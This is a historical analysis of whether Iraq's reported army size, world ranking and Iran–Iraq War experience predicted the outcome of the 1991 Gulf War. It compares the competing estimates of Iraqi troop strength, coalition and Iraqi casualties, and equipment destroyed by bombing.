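# Whether army size and other pre-war military rankings predicted the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War

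## The war over Kuwait and its result

In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the summer before. The war lasted six weeks, most of it spent bombing from the air, and ended with a four-day ground war. Beforehand, officials and journalists commonly described Iraq's army as the fourth largest in the world, hardened by eight years of war with Iran. Almost every published forecast put the coalition's losses far above the roughly 240 soldiers who died. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the official account to Congress, still credited Iraq with "the fourth largest army in the world" when explaining why the victory was impressive.

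Whether an army's size, ranking and experience could have predicted the result depends on what the result was, and parts of it are less settled than the speed of the victory suggests.

### From the invasion to the ceasefire

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, accused Kuwait of helping to hold down the price of oil. Iraq also accused Kuwait of pumping $2.4 billion worth of Iraqi oil from a field on the border, and wanted it to forgive Iraq's debts from the war with Iran. Iraqi forces invaded Kuwait on 2 August. Five days later President George Bush ordered American troops to Saudi Arabia. The number of Americans in the region rose to more than 90,000 by the end of August, more than 235,000 by 8 November and about 426,000 by mid-January, according to an Air Force chronology in *The Persian Gulf War* (Michael, 1994). The force in place by 8 November was large enough to defend Saudi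 Arabia, and Bush then sent over 150,000 more troops so that it could attack. On 29 November the United Nations Security Council authorised the use of force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991.

Americans made up about two thirds of the coalition at its peak, and the rest included Saudi, Kuwaiti, British, French and Italian forces. Iraq had about 43 divisions in the Kuwait theatre, which covered occupied Kuwait and the adjoining part of southern Iraq. A division is an army's standard large formation, made up of several brigades. An Iraqi division had 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers on paper, but many had far fewer. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), a study of why the war was so one-sided, describes the Iraqi layout as three layers. In the first, 26 divisions of conscript infantry held a belt of trenches and minefields along the Saudi border. Nine better-equipped army divisions waited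 behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-armed and most loyal troops, were well to the rear.

The air campaign began early on 17 January. Coalition aircraft soon controlled the sky and spent more than a month attacking targets across Iraq and the Kuwait theatre. Iraq launched one sizeable ground attack, on the deserted Saudi border town of Khafji at the end of January, and was quickly defeated. By 16 February the coalition had moved more than 200,000 troops far to the west, opposite the thinly guarded end of the Iraqi line. According to an Air Force account on the Pentagon's document site GulfLINK (1996), Iraq failed to notice the move because it had lost control of the air on the first day.

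On 24 February two divisions of US Marines broke into the Iraqi defences near the coast, while the main force swung round the western end in what became known as the "left hook". The conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers. Coalition troops reached Kuwait City on 26 February, and over that day and the next American armour destroyed the Republican Guard units in its way. Bush stopped the offensive on 28 February, 100 hours after it had begun.

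### Winner, duration and cost

A forecast of the Gulf War could be about who would win, how long the fighting would last, or how many soldiers would be lost. People who were right about one of these were often badly wrong about another, so the three kinds of forecast need to be judged separately.

Trevor Dupuy, a military historian, built a forecasting model from data on past battles and published his predictions before the war. *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast*, a later review by the Dupuy Institute, the research group that bears his name, finds that his team came close to predicting the war's total length of 42 days. Actual casualties (soldiers killed, wounded, missing or captured) fell below the bottom of his range. The duration forecast was also less successful than it seems, because nobody had foreseen that the war would consist of 38 days of bombing and a little over four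 days of ground fighting. Forecasts of the ground war should therefore be compared with the length of the ground fighting, and forecasts of the whole war with the full 42 days.

*The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) points out that the American military was confident it would win, but much less confident it could keep casualties to a level the public would accept. Saddam Hussein was counting on this, and argued before the war that Bush would be unable to go on once 5,000 Americans had died. The serious reason to worry about the size of Iraq's army was that an army with no prospect of winning in the field may still be big enough to inflict more casualties than its opponent will accept. Iraq's defeat does not refute that argument, which was about American casualties and not about who would win.

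The United States had 148 soldiers killed in action and 467 wounded, or 615 casualties in total. A forecast of 600 would therefore have been almost exact for casualties but four times too high for deaths. People often repeated pre-war estimates without saying whether they meant casualties or deaths.

### What the coalition lost

Biddle puts the coalition at 795,000 troops, its peak strength, and its dead at 240, of whom 148 were American. The fullest breakdown of the American losses comes from the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020), a compilation of Pentagon records:

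| Service | Killed in action | Other deaths | Wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 98 | 126 | 354 |
| Marine Corps | 24 | 44 | 92 |
| Air Force | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Navy and Coast Guard | 6 | 50 | 12 |
| Total | 148 | 235 | 467 |

Published figures differ mostly because writers count different groups of deaths. An Army history may give 98 dead, while a history of the whole war gives 148. A count of every American death in the region comes to 383. Accidents, illness and other causes outside combat killed 235 Americans, more than the fighting did. Of these, 84 died during Operation Desert Shield, the build-up before the fighting, and 151 during Operation Desert Storm, the war itself. The Pentagon's definition of "killed in action" also includes soldiers killed by their own side by mistake.

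The reported death toll also changed over time. On 1 March 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *The Numbers* listed 138 coalition soldiers killed in action, 79 of them American, with 45 Americans still missing. By July, MERIP's *The Other Face of War* (1991) listed 144 Americans killed and 479 wounded. The Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* gave 147 battle deaths in its 2010 edition and 148 in its 2020 edition. Counts for old wars nearly always change because someone has identified a missing soldier's remains, but the 2020 total still omits one pilot whose remains were recovered in Iraq in 2009. These revisions don't affect the scoring of forecasts that were wrong by thousands.

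The coalition's 240 deaths amounted to fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. Biddle compares this loss rate with those of other quick victories. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in the campaigns against Poland and France in 1939 and 1940 was more than twenty times as high.

The comparison is rough because the campaigns differed in length and using the coalition's peak strength of 795,000 makes its death rate look slightly low. Measured against the 605,000 troops that Mueller gives as its strength before the peak, the rate is nearer one in 2,500. But the choice of denominator can't explain a tenfold gap. The comparison also shows that the surprise lay in how few coalition troops died. Israel had routed larger Arab forces in six days, so a lopsided win in a short desert war had a precedent in 1990, but one with so few deaths among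 the winners did not. A forecast based on the best modern example would still have predicted ten times too many coalition deaths.

### How many Iraqi soldiers died

Outside estimates of Iraqi deaths range from 1,500 to 200,000, with no agreed figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses* noted at the time that the Pentagon's final report gave no estimate. The number affects the explanation for the coalition's low losses. If 100,000 Iraqis died, the losses were low because the coalition had annihilated its enemy, but if only a few thousand died, most of the Iraqi force had gone home, run away or surrendered.

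The earliest estimates of Iraqi deaths were the largest. Soon after the ceasefire, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, tentatively put the toll at 100,000, with a margin of error of at least 50 percent. The coalition commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, reportedly spoke of as many as 150,000. Mueller traces figures of this size largely to American intelligence's belief that about 540,000 Iraqi troops had been in the theatre. The coalition held some 87,000 prisoners and few others seemed to have escaped, so the rest were presumed dead. Later estimates of the number of troops were much lower, at 336,000 in one study and under 200,000 in Mueller's. With so many fewer soldiers to account for, there is little basis for a toll of 100,000 or more.

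Other analysts estimated Iraqi deaths from the fighting itself. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that within days of the ceasefire Dupuy estimated 30,000 to 40,000 dead, based partly on losses of weapons and equipment. William Arkin, a military analyst who visited Iraq that August, reconstructed the fighting and estimated 49,000 to 63,000 dead, more than half of them killed from the air. The demographer Beth Daponte used the midpoint, 56,000, in a wider study of the war's toll, *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (1993), but noted that much of Arkin's uncertainty came from not knowing how many Iraqis had been there, which is also the weakness of the subtraction.

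Estimates based on prisoners' accounts are lower. According to FRONTLINE's *Iraqi death toll*, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned by the US Air Force, used such accounts to estimate 10,000 to 12,000 deaths in the air campaign and up to 10,000 casualties on the ground. *The Wages of War* (Conetta, 2003) gives the most explicit estimate of this kind. Captured officers reported that bombing had killed an average of 2.5 per cent of their units. Applying that rate to 360,000 troops gives 9,000 deaths. Conetta added 3,000 to 6,000 deaths at airfields, depots and other fixed targets, and 8,000 to 10,500 in ground fighting, for a total of 20,000 to 26,000.

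The lowest estimates come from Mueller, who thinks that no more than a few thousand died in the Kuwait theatre, and John Heidenrich, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst on whose work Mueller draws. *Gulf war body count drops to 1,500 Iraqis* (Bellamy, 1993) gives Heidenrich's best estimate as 1,500 and his maximum as 6,500. They reason from the number of wounded prisoners. When American forces held 37,000 prisoners, only 800 needed medical care, and a fifth of those had conditions like dehydration. At that rate, all 87,000 prisoners would have included about 1,500 men with battle wounds. Modern wars tend to produce three wounded for each man killed, which suggests some 500 dead in the units the prisoners came from, plus an unknown number elsewhere. American troops buried only 577 Iraqis, and a chaplain who spent weeks driving over the battlefields looking for bodies found one or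 two a day.

The low and middle estimates rest on two conflicting kinds of testimony from the same prisoners. Mueller thinks the officers' rate is probably too high, because if bombing had killed one man in forty, the camps should have held far more wounded. Conetta replies in effect that many of those wounded early in the air war would have been evacuated long before the surrender, but Mueller answers that no such influx reached the hospitals in Baghdad and Basra. Mueller also doubts that the captured officers were a fair sample. They had presumably stayed with their troops and kept their units together, while units whose officers fled early scattered and gave the bombers a smaller target. The burial figure is weaker than it looks because, as Mueller concedes in a footnote, the Saudis may have done most of the burying, and they published no count. Men who surrendered at the first opportunity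 are also a poor sample of the units that stayed to fight.

Conetta's total also has weaknesses. He estimates deaths at fixed targets by assuming 1.5 to 3 per target, without a count to support the assumption. For the ground war, he extrapolates from a few well-studied battles. He reports 590 Iraqis killed in one of them, but Biddle, whom he cites, writes of some 600 "casualties", which would normally include the wounded. Part of the remaining gap exists because Mueller leaves out soldiers bombed elsewhere in Iraq. The evidence is consistent with a toll between several thousand and about 25,000, and doesn't allow much more precision.

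Higher totals still circulate, and some include civilians and people who died after the war. Daponte estimated that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly, another 35,000 people died in the uprisings that followed, and 111,000 died in 1991 from disease and other effects of wrecked power, water and transport systems. Adding Arkin's military figure gives 205,500 deaths from the war and its aftermath, a total that is little use for measuring the fighting. For the fighting alone, Heidenrich's 1,500 would mean about six Iraqi soldiers died for each one the coalition lost, and Conetta's range would mean between 80 and 110.

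## How large the Iraqi army was

When the ground attack began, about 200,000 Iraqi soldiers were probably in the Kuwait theatre, and the coalition outnumbered them by more than two to one. The belief that some 540,000 were there had shaped expectations before the war, as had the vaguer claim that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Both figures included soldiers who existed only on paper or were elsewhere. The belief in the 540,000 figure also inflated early estimates of how many Iraqi soldiers had died.

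### The world's fourth-largest army

Rankings of Iraq's army differed even before the war. In August 1990, less than two weeks after the invasion, the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Army* called it the fifth largest in the world, with a million men, more than the US Army and Marine Corps combined. Mueller considers it an exaggeration to rank Iraq fourth. He relies on *The Military Balance 1990–1991*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and places Iraq sixth at best, behind the Soviet Union, China, the United States, India and Vietnam. Without reservists, Iraq's forces were also smaller than those of Turkey, Iran and Pakistan, and so ninth at best. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American research group on air power, still ranks Iraq's army fourth, with 900,000 troops, fewer than the million reported by the Los Angeles Times,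 which ranked it fifth.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each ranking counts. Mueller ranks whole armed forces, including navies and air forces, and puts the United States third. Iraq had almost no navy and kept most of its men in the army, so it ranks higher when only ground troops are counted. On the newspaper's figures, it then overtakes the United States and moves from sixth to fifth.

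Iraq's rank also depends on the date of the estimate. In August 1990, American analysts believed that Iraq had an army of 1.1 million and was calling up another 400,000 men. An army of 1.5 million might well have ranked fourth or higher, but Mueller points out that many of the men called up never arrived. Iraq could therefore rank anywhere from fourth to ninth, depending on whether analysts counted sailors and airmen, whether they counted reservists, and whether they assumed that the reservists had reported for duty.

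Even a correct rank would have been a poor guide to the war's outcome. A ranking puts armies in order without showing how far apart they are, and it leaves out the industrial output and spending that broader measures such as the composite index of national capability (CINC) include. It compares single countries, while Iraq faced a coalition led by a country with far larger armed forces. It also counts soldiers who were far from Kuwait. Mueller notes that the Gulf War Air Power Survey credits Iraq with 1.1 million troops in 66 divisions. Only about 43 of those divisions were in the theatre.

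### What the million men and 6,000 tanks consisted of

Iraq had about 2.1 million able-bodied men between the ages of 15 and 49, so an army of 1.5 million would have taken nearly three in four of them. An army that takes so many can't be selective. Anthony Cordesman, a former government intelligence specialist who then worked for Senator John McCain, told the Los Angeles Times how this affected the quality of the million men already in uniform.

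Cordesman counted about 300,000 first-quality troops, with 240,000 in the Republican Guard and other elite front-line units and 60,000 in skilled support. These included 20 brigades of special forces and the chemical corps. Another 400,000 were regular soldiers of mixed quality, whose small units could be very good even where the larger formations were not. The remaining 300,000 or more were older reservists, recalled veterans of the war with Iran, and recruits, many of whom had only two to four weeks' training. He did not consider the figure of a million dishonest, but he called it "extremely misleading as a measure of combat capability".

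Cordesman's breakdown appeared in a newspaper five months before the war, so readers could have used it to discount the headline number. Leaving out the recruits and recalled men gives an army of 700,000, and counting only the first-quality troops gives 300,000. Cordesman also said the army was using its weakest soldiers to occupy ground and hold defensive positions. They were therefore likely to meet any attack first, while the best troops waited far behind them.

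The newspaper also mentioned a People's Militia that could supposedly raise as many as 850,000 men. The militia and an army of 1.5 million would together have needed 2.35 million men, more than all the able-bodied men of military age in Iraq. Some militiamen may have been outside that age range, but the two totals probably count many of the same people.

Iraq's tanks, about 6,000 in all, were a similar mixture. It had five T-54s, a Soviet design from the 1940s, for every T-72, its best model, so it had at most about 1,000 T-72s, and fewer if the 6,000 included other types. The T-72s in the theatre belonged to the armoured and mechanised divisions of the Republican Guard, so most Iraqi tank crews, and all those near the front, had older tanks.

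The Los Angeles Times reported that Iraq had 300 fighters and quoted an official who said it had 550 combat aircraft. The larger figure presumably included bombers and ground-attack planes. The Mitchell Institute ranks the Iraqi air force sixth in the world but adds that many of its aircraft were old. Neither the number nor the rank mattered much, because most of the air force stayed on the ground during the war and some of its pilots flew to safety in Iran.

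### How many soldiers were in the Kuwait theatre

American estimates of the Iraqi force in and around Kuwait rose from 150,000 in mid-August to 430,000 in late September and about 545,000 by January. For the January estimate, analysts identified 42 or 43 divisions and assumed that each had its nominal strength, which they took to be 11,500 to 12,000 men. Forty-three divisions of 12,000 make 516,000, and headquarters and other troops outside the divisions would account for most of the rest. Published versions of the January estimate range from 540,000 to 567,000.

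After the war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey used prisoners' accounts to correct the total, keeping the number of divisions but lowering the number of men in them. According to the prisoners, a full Iraqi division had no more than 10,000 men, and few had arrived in the theatre with that many. The most undermanned were at the western end of the front line, where the 48th Division had deployed with half its authorised strength. The survey assumed that eleven front-line divisions had 57 per cent of the strength that American intelligence had given them, and that the others had 85 per cent. This brought the total down to 420,000.

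The estimate then subtracts another fifth for soldiers on leave. Enlisted men had seven days at home for every 28 in the field, so one in five was away at any time, and those away when the bombing began rarely came back. That leaves 336,000 soldiers in the theatre on 17 January.

The survey describes 336,000 as a "not more than" figure because of how it was calculated. Eighty-five per cent of 11,500 to 12,000 is about 10,000 men, so the analysts in effect treated three quarters of the divisions as full. They also assumed that the fifth on leave included the men who had deserted in the autumn, so they made no separate deduction for deserters.

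A press account reprinted in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* supports a total of about this size. It draws on logs found in Iraqi bunkers and interviews with senior prisoners, and gives a maximum of 350,000. Many front-line units were at half strength, the best artillery units in the rear had little more than two thirds of their men, and Republican Guard units had about 80 per cent. The Republican Guard figure is consistent with full units that had a fifth of their men on leave. The artillery figure is lower, which suggests that the survey overestimated the strength of at least some units behind the front.

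The force shrank much further during the 38 days of bombing before the ground attack. The survey estimated from prisoners' reports that 84,000 to 100,000 soldiers deserted, and that bombing killed 10,000 to 12,000 and injured perhaps twice as many. When the ground attack began on 24 February, 200,000 to 222,000 were left.

The House Armed Services Committee reached a lower figure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated*, it concluded in April 1992 that as few as 183,000 Iraqis may have remained when the ground war began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* reports that the committee started from a nominal 567,000, which it thought might be as much as a third too high, and attributed 179,000 further losses to desertion and casualties. The two calculations compare as follows:

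| | Gulf War Air Power Survey | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal strength | 540,000 | 567,000 |
| After allowing for undermanned units | 420,000 | 362,000 |
| On leave when the bombing began | 84,000 | few |
| Deserters | 84,000–100,000 | 153,000 |
| Killed or injured by bombing | 30,000–36,000 | 26,000 |
| Remaining on 24 February | 200,000–222,000 | 183,000 |

The committee's deserters include everyone who had left since the units first deployed, whereas the survey counts only those who left during the air war and puts the earlier ones under leave. The committee's 362,000 is therefore not an estimate for mid-January, and its calculation includes no figure equivalent to the survey's 336,000. The two studies can be compared directly only for 24 February, when their estimates differ by between 17,000 and 39,000 men.

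Both studies rely heavily on accounts from the same prisoners, most of whom came from the undermanned front-line divisions in the west. The committee assumed that units throughout the theatre were about a third short of men. The survey's analysts thought this overstated the shortage, because the few prisoners from other areas described fuller units.

Mueller bases his own estimate on what happened to the Iraqi soldiers. The coalition overran nearly the whole theatre, so every Iraqi soldier who was there when the war began must have defected, deserted, surrendered, escaped or died. The coalition took 86,743 prisoners, a total that includes some displaced civilians, and 600 to 800 men had crossed the lines before the ground attack. Nobody counted the soldiers who escaped, but most of the guesses Mueller collects lie between 60,000 and 110,000. Adding a few thousand dead gives a total of roughly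 150,000 to 200,000.

Mueller applies this total to the beginning of the war, because he thinks few men deserted once the bombing had started. Most soldiers were more than 100 miles inside unfamiliar territory, with execution squads in their units, and a man who avoided the roads had to find his way across open desert. Mueller thinks the great majority of deserters had gone home on leave before the war and stayed there. The survey, by contrast, puts desertions during the bombing at up to 100,000.

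Accounts from prisoners who had seen their units shrink are better evidence about desertion than an argument about how hard it was to walk home, although some prisoners may have counted comrades who had failed to return from leave. Either way, the dispute is about when the men left. Mueller's method and the two official studies give similar numbers for 24 February, even though his relies on a count of prisoners and theirs rely on what prisoners told interrogators. A reasonable estimate is that about 200,000 Iraqi troops faced the ground attack.

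Wartime estimates of the Iraqi army's size became less accurate as the war went on. American intelligence was about 60 per cent too high for mid-January. Coalition planners allowed for some losses during the bombing, but on the eve of the ground attack they still thought that nearly 450,000 Iraqis remained, more than twice the true number. The Los Angeles Times compared a figure of more than 500,000 with one of 183,000, but the first was for the whole war and the second was for its last days, after desertion and bombing had reduced the army.

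### Why the estimate was too high

Mueller attributes the overestimate largely to Washington's decision to allow no reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq or occupied Kuwait before the fighting began, for fear of starting the war too early.

The ban on flights can't be the main explanation. Intelligence had the number of divisions about right, and its figures were much better for weapons than for men. CIA analysts later counted 3,475 tanks and 2,475 artillery pieces in photographs taken on 15 January. The estimates had been 4,280 and 3,110, about a quarter too high. The estimate for armoured personnel carriers, which carry infantry into battle, was slightly too low. Soldiers were much harder to count than vehicles, because a photograph of a dug-in position doesn't show whether 100 men live there or 50. The coalition learned how empty the units were mainly from prisoners and captured logs, and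 most of those came too late to affect its plans.

Analysts also had good reason to prefer a high estimate to a low one. If they underestimated the Iraqi army, coalition soldiers might die as a result, while an overestimate would merely bring more troops and bombs than necessary. Saddam Hussein also had reason to exaggerate, because he hoped that a large army would deter an attack. Mueller argues that the overestimate delayed the ground offensive and led to unnecessary bombing. But it also brought to the Gulf a force so overwhelming that many Iraqis gave up without a fight, which he thinks helped to limit the killing.

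The high figure stayed in use after evidence against it had appeared. The Pentagon's final report to Congress repeated it in April 1992, the same month the House committee published its correction, and Schwarzkopf's autobiography gave 545,000 without qualification a year and a half after the war. Mueller cites a newspaper report that an early version of the Pentagon document had acknowledged a much lower Iraqi strength, and that someone removed the passage before Congress saw it. The Los Angeles Times gave an account more favorable to the Pentagon, in which officials accepted that desertion and bombing had probably depleted the Iraqi force but refused to give a number, maintaining that the size of the arsenal mattered more. Schwarzkopf and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had disliked counting enemy soldiers since Vietnam and preferred to count divisions and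 brigades, a method that overstates an army's size when its units are short of soldiers.

At his briefing on 27 February 1991, Schwarzkopf showed charts with 623,000 Iraqis facing 443,000 coalition troops. He told reporters that the Iraqis had outnumbered his forces by at least three to two, and by two to one in fighting troops, since fewer Iraqis worked in support. Mueller records that Schwarzkopf was still making the claim well after the war.

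Schwarzkopf's totals were both wrong in ways that favoured his claim. His Iraqi figure exceeded even the nominal strength of the units that intelligence had identified, and his coalition figure was far too low. The Dupuy Institute puts the coalition's ground troops at about 540,000. His point about support troops was fair in principle, because a modern Western army needs many people to supply it and maintain its equipment. But even if all 222,000 Iraqis in the survey's higher estimate had been fighting soldiers, they could have outnumbered the coalition's fighting soldiers by two to one only if four out of five coalition ground troops had been in support.

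Forecasters outside government had little chance of avoiding these errors. Trevor Dupuy's team worked from published reports and based its forecast on 480,000 Iraqi troops and 435,000 coalition troops.

### What bombing did to Iraqi weapons

The Pentagon's argument that weapons mattered more than soldiers has some force, since a division with its tanks and guns intact can be dangerous even when short of men. Before sending in ground troops, coalition commanders wanted aircraft to halve the fighting power of the Iraqi army in the theatre, and they measured progress mostly by counting destroyed equipment. Their agencies disagreed sharply about the count. Central Command was Schwarzkopf's headquarters, and its claims were several times higher than those of the CIA:

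| | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the theatre on 15 January, from photographs | 3,475 | 3,080 | 2,475 |
| Destroyed by 23 February, Central Command | 1,688 | 929 | 1,452 |
| Destroyed by 23 February, CIA | 524 | 245 | 255 |
| Still in Iraqi hands on 1 March | 842 | 1,412 | 279 |

The CIA counted only damage visible in overhead images. A bomb could wreck a tank in its earth shelter without leaving any mark visible from above, so the agency's figures were a minimum. Central Command relied on pilots' reports and video from their aircraft, and discounted the claims because pilots tend to overstate their success. It counted each tank claimed by an A-10 ground-attack aircraft as one third of a kill and each one claimed by an F-111F bomber as half a kill.

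After the war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey judged that Central Command's totals for tanks and artillery pieces destroyed were each about 300 too high. Subtracting the excess leaves about 1,390 tanks and 1,150 artillery pieces, or 40 per cent of the tanks and 47 per cent of the artillery that Iraq had in the theatre. The percentages that Central Command announced during the war were almost identical, at 39 for tanks and 47 for artillery, because it had overestimated both the number of weapons destroyed and the number Iraq started with by similar proportions.

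The correction may still be too small. In the areas held by three armoured and mechanised divisions of the Republican Guard, Central Command claimed 388 tanks destroyed by the eve of the ground attack, but a later study of photographs found 166. Those divisions account for 222 of the survey's 300 surplus tanks, so its theatre-wide figure is right only if the claims for all the other divisions were nearly correct. That is possible, because units near the front had weaker air defences and poorer shelters, and prisoners from several of them said bombing had destroyed almost all their equipment. But prisoners from the 12th Armoured Division put their losses at around 10 per cent.

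Ground inspections covered too few tanks to settle the question. The largest team examined 163, about 6 per cent of those that Iraq had lost. It found 145 hits on 85 of them, and only 28 of those hits came from munitions delivered by aircraft. The other 78 tanks had no hits, which suggests that their crews had abandoned them in working order. The team saw only the eastern part of the theatre, but the heaviest bombing damage was in the west.

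If the survey's figures are right, Iraq still had around 2,100 tanks, 2,150 armoured personnel carriers and 1,300 artillery pieces in the theatre on 24 February, despite the bombing. If Central Command had exaggerated Iraq's losses by more than the survey allows for, Iraq had more.

Iraq lost most of its remaining equipment in the next few days. By 1 March it had lost 76 per cent of the tanks it had in the theatre in January, 54 per cent of the personnel carriers and 89 per cent of the artillery. These totals include equipment that Iraqi troops abandoned as well as equipment that the coalition hit. Artillery losses were the highest partly because the guns had to be towed, and retreating units mostly left them behind. The Republican Guard lost a smaller share of its tanks and artillery than the rest of the army, partly because it had a shorter route home. It began with 27 per cent of the tanks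 and 13 per cent of the artillery, and ended with 39 per cent of the surviving tanks and 60 per cent of the surviving artillery.

### The force ratio under each count

A force ratio means little unless it counts the same kind of soldier on both sides. The Iraqi figures cover ground troops in the theatre, so the right comparison is with the coalition's 540,000 ground troops and not with its peak total of 795,000, which included sailors and airmen. Les Aspin, the chairman of the House committee, set 183,000 Iraqis against allied forces of roughly 700,000, a ratio of nearly four to one, but his allied total seems to have included people who were not in the ground force. Keeping the coalition at 540,000 throughout gives these ratios:

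| Iraqi count | Iraqi troops | Coalition ground troops for each Iraqi |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal strength | 545,000 | 1.0 |
| Coalition planners, eve of the ground attack | 450,000 | 1.2 |
| Gulf War Air Power Survey, 17 January | 336,000 | 1.6 |
| Gulf War Air Power Survey, 24 February | 200,000–222,000 | 2.4–2.7 |
| House committee, 24 February | 183,000 | 3.0 |

Schwarzkopf's coalition forces were not outnumbered on any of these counts. Even if every Iraqi unit had been full, the two sides would have been equal. By the time of the ground attack the coalition had a large advantage, though no more than the three-to-one superiority that a traditional military rule recommends to an attacker. That rule is only about winning, so it gives no reason to expect a victory with just one death for every 3,000 of the attacker's soldiers.

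The overcount of Iraqi troops also explains only part of the error in the casualty forecasts. The committee's count of 183,000 Iraqis works out to about 300 soldiers for each of the 615 American casualties. If all 545,000 had been present and had inflicted casualties at the same rate, the United States would have suffered about 1,800, which is three times the real figure but well short of a forecast of many thousands. Casualties might have risen more than proportionally, because fuller units could have held their positions longer. But the ratio for the whole theatre doesn't describe the fighting very well, because the two sides were close to equal in number in some of the most important battles, and the coalition's losses were tiny there too.

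According to the survey, about three quarters of the men the Iraqi force lost between 17 January and 24 February had deserted. The desertions improved the coalition's force ratio, and they were also evidence of how willing the remaining soldiers were to fight. Deserters from the front-line divisions told interrogators that most of the men still in their units would surrender at the first opportunity.

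## Iraq's battle experience and how it was judged

The Western press had been calling Iraq's army "battle-hardened" for months when its soldiers deserted in early 1991. Iraq had fought Iran from September 1980 to the summer of 1988, while the United States had not fought a long war since Vietnam. Years of fighting can give an army generals who have moved whole divisions under fire and soldiers who have lived through shelling, and counts of men and tanks don't include that experience. It therefore seemed an Iraqi advantage even to people who doubted the numbers.

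### The war with Iran

Pelletiere and Johnson (1991) gave the Iraqi army its highest American rating in *Lessons Learned*, a US Army War College study of the Iran–Iraq War. The Marine Corps had already issued the study in 1990, before the fighting in the Gulf began. They wrote that Iraq had emerged from the war with Iran as "a superpower in the Persian Gulf". Iraq, with 16 million people, had raised and trained an army of a million and used it to beat Iran, which had 45 million people.

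Iraq began its war with Iran by invading with seven of its twelve divisions, five of which went into the southern province of Khuzestan. Iran's revolutionary government had purged the army and had only about 75,000 troops available to meet them. The invasion stalled anyway, and in the summer of 1982 the Iranians crossed into Iraq.

For most of the next six years Iraq was on the defensive. Its generals built deep fortifications supported by large numbers of guns. They kept armoured reserves further back, which could drive along specially built roads to any point where the line was giving way. The Iranian attackers were mostly Revolutionary Guards, brave light infantry with little training, whose commanders relied on sending in more and more men. According to Pelletiere and Johnson, the Iraqis held a 730-mile front in this way against assaults by as many as 200,000 Iranians. They consider Karbala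 V, an Iranian offensive near Basra in January 1987, the decisive battle, and think Iran never recovered from losing it.

Saddam Hussein kept the army largely on static defence until 1986, then gave his generals more control. In 1988 they went on the offensive. They planned each attack in detail, rehearsed it on mock-ups, and used far more men and guns than the Iranians had. *Iraq's Economic and Military Vulnerabilities* (Clawson and Carus 1990), a Washington Institute for Near East Policy paper, cites an estimate that in heavy fighting each Iraqi gun fired as much in a day as the US Army allowed for a week. Chemical weapons made up for the army's slowness. The Los Angeles Times reported that Iraq used nerve gas to pin down Iranian defenders until its troops could overrun them, and mustard gas, which lingers on the ground, to hold up Iranian attacks. By the end of the war, the army could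 drive deep into enemy-held territory and supply itself there for about a week.

Writers disagree about how much of this was skill. A reviewer on the historian Daniel Pipes's website objected that Pelletiere, in his later book *The Iran-Iraq War*, credited far-sighted strategy and fighting ability for a victory that most writers attributed to attrition and poison gas. The reviewer also noted that Pelletiere still rated the Iraqi army highly after its defeat in 1991.

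Some of the evidence behind the favourable view was weak. Pelletiere and Johnson could not interview any officers from either side, so they relied on intelligence reports, published sources and a two-day meeting with intelligence specialists who had followed the war. These sources could reasonably support a description of how Iraq arranged its defences, but they were poor evidence for the claims that morale was good and that officers would back Saddam "to the hilt".

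Their detailed findings were also more cautious than their summary. They called the Iraqis superb in defence, but wrote that Iraq's skill at combining tanks, infantry and artillery was very effective "against light infantry". They found that Iraqi generals were more comfortable reacting to an enemy than taking the initiative. Because Iraq had never faced an efficient air force, the two authors made control of the air the first operational task in any war with it.

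### Doubts before the war

Carus, who wrote the military half of the Washington Institute paper, thought Iraq's victories in 1988 might be misleading. Iraqi tanks, infantry and artillery had worked together better that year than before, but Iran could no longer resist effectively. Iraqi armour had never fought a well-trained and well-equipped opponent, so nobody knew how Iraqi forces would perform against one.

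Other Iraqi strengths had depended on conditions that would not return. Iraq's artillery had been able to fire freely because battles with Iran rarely lasted more than a few days, but an embargo would now force it to save shells. Iraq had used its 3,900 tank transporters to shift divisions quickly along the front, but Carus expected coalition aircraft to find and destroy any large formation on the move.

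The Los Angeles Times had reported similar doubts in August 1990. Only about a third of Iraq's soldiers were experienced front-line troops. Cordesman's lowest grade included recalled veterans of the Iranian war, so he evidently didn't think service in that war made someone a good soldier. American officials thought commanders were fairly competent up to the level of a corps, a group of several divisions. One official described a "rubber layer" of Saddam's relatives and loyalists above that level. Saddam rotated successful generals so that none became too strong, and American officials said he had personally shot the general who lost the battle of Khorramshahr in 1982. Formal Soviet training had left officers so obedient that they often didn't know what to do when a battle didn't go as they had been taught.

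Pelletiere and Johnson disagreed with much of this. They described a professional General Staff with no interest in politics, and an army that adapted when a plan failed. The two accounts differ partly because they cover different periods. Saddam's control had loosened after 1986, and the newspaper's sources thought the officer corps had improved in the previous three years. But Pelletiere and Johnson agreed with the newspaper that Iraq could execute officers who failed badly, and that this discouraged officers from acting on their own.

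One American analyst who had spent years studying the Iraqi military told the Los Angeles Times what would happen if Iraq attacked American forces: "We would kick the heck out of them." Without that context, the quote looks like a correct forecast of the war. The same article warned that an American force of 100,000, even with far better air and naval power, was unlikely to drive 150,000 dug-in Iraqis out of southern Kuwait without massive losses.

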